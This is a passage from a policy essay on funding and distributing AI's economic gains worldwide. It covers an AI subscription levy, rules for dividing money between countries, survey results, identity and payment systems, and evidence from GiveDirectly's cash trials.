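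The Global Justice Fund would pay each country's government the same amount for every resident. The Global Justice Project's *How to Get There* puts the payment at about €1,900 per resident at its peak in the 2030s, made up of €850 for climate investment, €630 for health and €420 for education. From 2026 to 2100, the payments would average 2.2% of the economy in North America and Oceania and 8.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. Governments would have to meet targets on emissions, schooling, health and inequality, but could largely choose how to do so.

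Budget decisions would need the support of 55% of countries, together representing 60% of the world's people. EU governments use a similar rule for most laws, with a population threshold of 65%. Europe, North America and Oceania have about four times as many votes in the IMF as they would have in proportion to population, so this rule would be a large shift in power.

The report predicts fierce opposition, including from people who are not especially rich. It estimates that 10% to 20% of people in rich countries would be close to losing out. It also calls its plan "arguably too moderate", because giving everyone the schooling and health care that rich countries now provide would require a fund about four times as large.

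Collecting the taxes is a greater obstacle than either of these. They would work only if nearly every government where very rich people live or keep their assets agreed to collect them. The American government, which would have to collect from many of the richest people, has opposed a much smaller charge on ships. Taxpayers in rich countries could also object that a majority elsewhere would decide how to spend their money, although poorer countries could make the reverse complaint about the IMF today.

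Another objection is that founders of growing companies would have to sell or hand over their shares quickly, and that some would invest less or move. A fortune that earned 7% a year and was taxed at 20% a year would halve in less than five years. The project accepts that the wealth tax will shrink its own base, so it uses the early revenue to buy assets. If the tax worked, it would capture a good deal of AI wealth without anyone having to decide which income came from AI. But it would apply to owners because they were rich, whether or not they had used other people's data.

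### An AI levy modelled on the ticket levy

The ticket levy is the easiest of these schemes to copy. A government could add a small, visible charge to AI subscriptions, collect it through its own tax authority alongside VAT, and send the money to a common fund. Each country could act alone, and a company could not avoid the charge by moving its headquarters, just as it cannot avoid a digital services tax that way.

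The following estimate assumes that:

- companies have sold 150 million personal plans and 50 million business accounts worldwide;
- customers pay an extra $1 a month on a personal plan and $4 on a business account;
- countries hold subscriptions in proportion to their economic output;
- nobody cancels because of the charge, and governments pass on all the money.

The subscription numbers are guesses. The first amounts to about one paid plan for every seven ChatGPT users. If every country took part, personal plans would raise $1.8 billion a year and business accounts $2.4 billion.

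| Who takes part | Share of world output | Raised in a year | Per person worldwide | Per person if shared among the 800 million poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France alone | 3% | $126 million | 1.5 cents | 16 cents |
| The European Union | 18% | $756 million | 9 cents | 95 cents |
| Every country except the United States and China | 57% | $2.4 billion | 29 cents | $3.00 |
| Every country | 100% | $4.2 billion | 51 cents | $5.25 |

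An AI levy in the European Union would raise more than three times Unitaid's average yearly income and about 27 times what vaccine makers pay under the WHO flu framework. It could pay for a substantial health or education programme, but not a dividend for everyone on Earth. Even a dollar a month each would take about 24 times the amount in the last row, which would mean a $24 charge on a $20 personal plan.

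A percentage charge on AI bills would include the growing number of businesses that pay by the amount they use, which a charge on accounts would miss. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's sales would total $67 billion over a full year, and 1% of that would be $670 million, or about 8 cents per person worldwide.

The American government might retaliate against an AI levy, as it has against digital services taxes. Charging every seller alike, as the ticket levy charged Air France and its foreign rivals, may not prevent this, since Washington opposed the shipping charge even though it treated all ships alike. The ticket levy was better protected by not needing an international vote. Washington could stop the shipping plan by persuading a few dozen governments to hesitate, but it would have to press each country with an AI levy separately.

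France's experience also suggests that governments should make the earmark harder to cancel. They could sign agreements with the common fund that last at least seven years, as EU members do with their budget, and that require several years' notice from any government that wants to stop paying early. The fund should also be a legal body that can hold money and sue for what it is owed. French budget rules that first applied in 2025 already require the recipient of an earmarked tax to have its own legal personality.

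## Dividing the money between countries and getting it to people

If governments or companies raised $50 billion in a year for the people whose data trained AI models, someone would still have to divide it between countries and get it to them. That sum is about twelve times what the small charge on AI subscriptions would raise if every country adopted it, and a seventh of the yearly payout that Sanders's office expects from his fund.

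### Three ways to divide $50 billion

The simplest rule gives everyone the same amount, $6.02. India would receive almost $9 billion and the United States about $2 billion. Equal shares suit the argument that AI draws on common knowledge, and the fund would need to know only each country's population. Even that can be hard to find out, as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which went 40 years without a census after 1984. A government that received $6 per resident could also gain $60 million by overstating its population by 10 million.

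If the fund paid only the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get $62.50. The $3 line is adjusted for the lower prices in poor countries. Where prices are 40% of those in the United States, someone on the line lives on about $1.20 a day at market exchange rates, so $62.50 would be about 14% of their income for a year.

The third rule divides the money by data contribution, using the amount of text in each language as a crude measure. If the money were divided in proportion to the text in Common Crawl, Hindi speakers would share about $100 million, or less than 20 cents each, while an English speaker would get dozens of times as much. Better measurement would probably raise the shares of small languages, but it is unlikely to reverse the advantage of rich countries, which also appeared in the simulation for genetic data.

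| Rule | Recipients | Each gets | Sub-Saharan Africa gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per head | 8.3 billion people | $6 | About $8 billion |
| Extreme poverty only | 800 million people | $62.50 | About $33 billion |
| Measured data contribution | Mainly people who write online | Cents in some languages, dollars in others | Probably well under $8 billion |

An extra dollar also matters more to people who have less. If its value is inversely proportional to income, as economists often assume, $6 is worth as much to someone on $1,000 a year as $300 is to someone on $50,000. An equal split would therefore send much of the money to people who would benefit little from it.

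The poverty rule would give nothing to a Polish programmer or a Brazilian teacher whose writing trained the models. It would also require officials to distinguish someone living on $2.90 a day from a neighbour living on $3.10, when neither has a payslip. Paying everyone in the poorest districts avoids checking individual incomes but includes some better-off people. A compromise would share half the money equally among everyone and half among people in extreme poverty, giving everyone $3 and those in extreme poverty another $31.

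None of these rules favours the country that collected the money. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) supports that choice, arguing that the money a country collects shows what it can tax, not who has a claim to it. One remedy it lists is formulary allocation, in which countries divide a multinational's profits by an agreed formula based on factors such as its sales, staff and assets in each country. A formula that included population would send money to countries with few paying customers, but the countries with many customers would have to agree to it.

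### What people in 64 countries wanted

The Collective Intelligence Project worked with the Windfall Trust on its 2026 survey, which asked 1,041 people in 64 countries questions like these. The reason people chose most often for sharing AI's benefits was shared human knowledge, at 46%, and it led in every income group. Job losses came first in Europe, by 41% to 39%, and in the Middle East and North Africa, where 50% chose them.

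Most respondents put need ahead of equal shares. If money were short, 55% preferred to give more to fewer people in genuine need. When choosing which regions to serve first, 64% would go to the poorest even if AI had not caused their poverty, and 65% would start where need was greatest even if that made distribution slower. These choices are closer to the second row of the table, although a plurality saw AI as a common inheritance, a reason that fits equal shares.

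Respondents also seemed inconsistent about cash. If AI automated many jobs, 57% would want free public services such as health care and housing for their own community, and only 10% would want cash. But 67% said a global AI fund should send cash directly to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust their governments to provide them. In the survey, 56% distrusted their government to do what is right and 27% trusted it. Corruption was the most common worry about a global fund, at 49%, followed by government interference at 32%. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. A town can run a clinic, while a distant fund would have to build one in a place it hardly knows, so someone could sensibly want services from the town and cash from the fund.

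Among respondents, 52% preferred a small team of experts to run a fund that was just starting, but 69% wanted a large representative council once the fund operated worldwide. Asked how to choose the council's members, 48% said mainly for expertise, 34% by election and 11% by government appointment. These answers do not settle who would judge the candidates' expertise, or how the council could claim to represent respondents when most of them did not choose election.

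The survey recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone had reliable internet access, 67% were under 35, and most lived in cities. The sample averaged only 16 respondents per country, and the Collective Intelligence Project does not present the results as a nationally representative poll. The people respondents most wanted to help were the least likely to be in the sample. The questions assumed that a global fund would exist, which the Windfall Trust hopes to bring about. The large gaps, such as 67% against 9%, are probably informative about young internet users, but the narrow ones, such as the European result, may not be meaningful.

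### Whether cheap AI counts as a share

AI companies can reply that they already share the gains by giving their products away or selling them cheaply. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated how much American users gain. In March 2026 they offered each of about 1,900 users a single amount between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. From the share who accepted each amount, they calculated that the average user would want $124.50.

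The consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning what the tools are worth to users beyond what they pay, comes to $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates it at $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on the main chatbots in 2025, so most of the value seems to go to the people using them.

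The median user, however, would give up the tools for about $11 a month. The average is so much higher because some people value them far more, and 12% turned down even $500. No one received any money, so the answers may not match what people would do. The researchers also didn't subtract losses, such as the income of an illustrator whose clients now use an image generator.

Even the median gain of about $137 a year is more than 20 times the $6 equal share. But people get this gain from using AI, not from having helped to make it. A novelist who avoids chatbots gets none of it, and neither does a farmer who has no phone but whose language appears in the training data. The dollar amounts would also be lower in poor countries. Someone living on $3 a day might accept $2 to give up a chatbot, even if it helps her more than it helps an American, because $2 is worth more to her.

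*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares ways that companies and governments could widen access to AI. When it was written, ChatGPT's $20 monthly plan was the same price everywhere, and a year of it cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Charging less in poorer countries would help, although people elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. In August 2025, OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, then less than $5.

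Dennis and colleagues also explain that recipients may prefer money to an AI subscription because they can spend it on food or a roof as well as on AI. At $20 a month, $50 billion would buy a year's access for about 208 million people. Since half of American users would give up every chatbot for about $11 a month, many recipients would probably rather have the cash.

Access to AI does not automatically produce income. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, written for the United Nations, notes that putting a tool to use also takes skills, good data and changes in how people work. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It saved patients' sight because a network of clinics was already there to treat them. The Windfall Trust adds that cheaper goods from richer countries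 may do little for local transport, energy or housing.

The remaining objection is that a company can raise its prices, change its model or withdraw it. The UN panel warns that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over their standards and safeguards. Open weights, the downloadable files that contain a trained model, partly solve this because the developer can't take them back. Users still need computers to run them, and anyone can strip out the safeguards. The panel estimates that more than 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages have enough of a foundation for AI systems to include them, but most models serve only a small fraction.

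*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines three aims: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) gives examples of what countries could share: datasets in many languages, small models that run on modest computers, and credits for computing time, much as India built a public payment system that any bank can use. Owners of AI patents could license them jointly, as drug companies have done with some medicines.

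These measures would give countries some control, which cheap subscriptions do not. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects how AI's benefits spread, so politics may limit these measures. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, respondents in sub-Saharan Africa were the most likely to choose AI tools for communities, but only 19% did. Access is a benefit worth extending, but it is hard to call it a share of the income when the company can end it and the recipient cannot spend it.

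### Proving that each person is real and counted once

To send cash to people in every country, a fund would have to:

1. enrol each person once;
2. get permission to operate from each government;
3. move the money into the country and exchange it for local currency;
4. pay it into an account or onto a phone;
5. make sure that people can turn it into cash.

National identity systems would cover most people, but about 850 million have no official ID, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*. The most common obstacles to getting one are the cost and the travel.

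Instead of relying on documents, a fund could scan fingerprints or irises and compare each new scan with all the earlier ones. Errors then grow with the square of the number of people. If the system wrongly matches two strangers with probability $f$, enrolling $N$ people produces about

$$\frac{fN^2}{2}$$

false matches. With an error rate of one in a trillion and 8.3 billion people, that is about 34 million, each of which could cause the fund to turn away someone who had never enrolled. An error rate 100 times lower would still produce about 340,000. The fund would need staff to hear appeals in hundreds of languages.

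People can also drop out after enrolment. India has given more than a billion people an identity number linked to their fingerprints and irises. Economists ran an experiment in the state of Jharkhand, where the government began requiring a fingerprint check before people could collect subsidised food. The check alone did not reduce theft from the programme, and people who had not previously registered an ID received about 10% less.

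World, formerly Worldcoin, has come closest to a worldwide register. Sam Altman co-founded it, and its early plans described a possible route to a basic income funded by AI. A person looks into a metal sphere, the Orb, which photographs both irises and converts the images into a code. If nobody already enrolled has a matching code, the person receives a World ID, a way to prove online that they are a unique human without giving their name. In many countries, people who enroll have also received World's cryptocurrency.

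World had enrolled roughly 17 million people by the end of 2025, about 0.2% of the global population. Kenya suspended it within days of its launch in 2023, when crowds queued for tokens worth about $50, and a Kenyan court later ordered it to delete the data. In 2024, Spain told it to stop collecting scans. In 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred it from paying for scans, reasoning that payment could keep people from consenting freely. A worldwide dividend would face the same objection if people had to give an iris scan to receive it.

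The tokens' value came from what other people would pay for them, not from a share of AI income. By the end of 2025, their price had fallen more than 90% from its March 2024 peak.

World now markets itself mainly as a way to keep bots out. It raised $52 million in July 2026 to expand the use of its IDs on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October it introduced tools that let banks check whether a customer is human (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). The full proof still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, 2026, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*), so someone in a remote village would face a long journey, as with a national ID.

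### From the fund's account to a person's hand

About 1.3 billion adults have no bank or mobile-money account, according to the World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025). About 900 million of them have a mobile phone and could receive payments on it if they signed up for mobile money, but the other 400 million have no phone. The share of adults with an account is 58% in sub-Saharan Africa and 53% in the Middle East and North Africa. Having an account may not be enough, since 300 million accounts are idle, according to CGAP's *What's Next for Financial Inclusion?*.

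Fees are the next obstacle. The World Bank's *Remittance Prices Worldwide* puts the average cost of sending money abroad at 6.36%. On the World Bank's standard transfer of $200, that is $12.72, more than twice the whole $6 dividend. The World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home* gives averages of about 4% for digital services and 7% for cash. At the end of 2024, banks charged 13.4%, according to the World Bank, while mobile money cost about 4%.

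A fund could avoid these prices by sending one large transfer to each country, converting it to local currency once, and dividing it through the local payment system. The cost for each person would then be mostly the local charge. In Kenya, withdrawing the equivalent of $6 from a mobile-money account costs roughly 22 cents, or about 4%. The fund would also need honest local staff. In 2023 GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, disclosed that staff in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had diverted about $900,000 by registering recipients' SIM cards and keeping control of them.

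A bad exchange rate can cost recipients far more than the fees. In 2020 and 2021, Lebanese banks converted the UN's aid dollars at rates well below the street rate, and recipients lost between a third and a half of the value. A fund could pay in dollars where people can spend them. It could also refuse to pay anyone in a country that doesn't offer a fair rate, but that would punish residents for their government's policy.

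Sanctions can stop a transfer. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, the UN had to fly in dollar banknotes because banks would not move the money. The UN Security Council has since exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes it imposes. But a dividend that also goes to the rich may not count as humanitarian aid, and banks tend to refuse payments when in doubt. Covering Iranians, Syrians and Cubans would probably require explicit permission from the American government, among others, and no fund could expect to pay North Koreans individually.

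Finally, a government can block a foreign body's payments to its citizens, tax those payments, or cut its own benefits by the same amount. Dennis and colleagues note that governments may object to outsiders deciding who gets what, especially when the sums are large, while sending the money through governments exposes it to political interference. A possible solution is an agreement under which the government checks identities and audits the payments, but the money never enters its budget. Such an agreement would be easier to reach in India or Brazil, which already have fast public payment systems, than in a country at war.

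### What trials of cash have found

The strongest evidence on cash in poor countries comes from two randomised experiments with GiveDirectly's payments in rural Kenya. One began in 2018 and covered 295 villages. GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 of them about $22.50 a month, or 75 cents a day, for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages got the same monthly amount for two years, and those in 71 others got about $500 at once. The remaining 100 villages received nothing and served as the comparison.

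After about two years, people in the paid villages had started more businesses and earned more from them, mainly outside farming. They did not work fewer hours overall, though some moved from wage jobs to self-employment. The lump sum and the 12-year promise did more for business than two years of small payments, even though people on the two monthly plans had received the same amount so far. People who expected 12 years of income were more willing to join savings clubs, where members pay in each month and take turns collecting the whole pot. A dividend that people expect to last can therefore do more than one of the same size that they expect to end.

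The other experiment measured how cash payments affected recipients' neighbours. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households, and the researchers randomised which of 653 villages received the money and how many villages in each area did. The payments amounted to more than 15% of the local economy's yearly output. Households that received nothing also increased their spending by more than a tenth, because recipients bought from local shops and the shops' earnings reached other households. Prices rose by only about 0.1%. Each dollar sent raised local output by about $2.50, though the margin of error is wide.

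A follow-up in 2025 found that infant deaths in recipient households had fallen by nearly half. The drop was largest when the money arrived around the time of a birth and a health centre was nearby, which suggests that cash works best where people have services to spend it on.

Two of GiveDirectly's co-founders were among the economists who ran the first experiment, and one of them also worked on the second. They had an interest in good results, though random assignment limits how much that could affect the findings. Both experiments covered small areas where shops had spare capacity to meet the extra demand. If $50 billion went to the world's poorest people, payments in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would equal several per cent of the country's output, and prices might rise more than they did in the Kenyan villages.

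### The smallest payment worth sending

Let $E$ be the yearly cost of keeping a person on the register, $F$ the fixed cost of each payment, $n$ the number of payments a year and $p$ the share lost in currency exchange and other percentage fees. If the fund will accept losing at most a share $s$ of the money on the way, the yearly amount $A$ has to satisfy

$$A \ge \frac{E + nF}{s - p}.$$

Suppose that enrolling someone costs $3 and lasts five years, so $E$ is 60 cents, and that each payment costs 20 cents. If percentage fees take 2% and the fund accepts losing 15% overall, one payment a year is worth sending if it is at least about $6.15. Monthly payments would have to total about $23 a year. These costs are guesses, but they put the $6 equal share just below the minimum for one payment a year.

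Recipients also lose earnings when they collect the money. Someone who earns $3 in an eight-hour day and spends two hours on the trip gives up about 75 cents. Adding that to $F$ raises the minimum to about $12. A dollar might be worth sending where people already have accounts and governments can pay them at almost no cost, but those people tend to need it least.

The Kenyan adults on monthly payments received $270 a year, 45 times the equal share, so their results are a poor guide to whether $6 a year would do any good. The $62.50 payment to people in extreme poverty is much larger than its delivery costs, and would probably do more good as a single payment than as $5.20 a month.

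The same $50 billion could instead fund payments that match the larger Kenyan ones. After 10% for delivery, it would give $1,000 each to 45 million households. At five people per household, the 800 million poorest people make up about 160 million households, so a fund that raised $50 billion every year could pay all of them once in less than four years. The AI levy's $4.2 billion a year would cover fewer than 4 million households a year, so paying all of them once would take more than 40 years.

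Contributors above the poverty line would get nothing from this. To pay them too, the fund could credit everyone's $6 to an account each year and pay it out only when the balance was large enough to be worth collecting. At 3% interest, five years of credits would come to about $32. Many people in rich countries would probably never claim that, and the fund could add the unclaimed money to its payments to the poorest.
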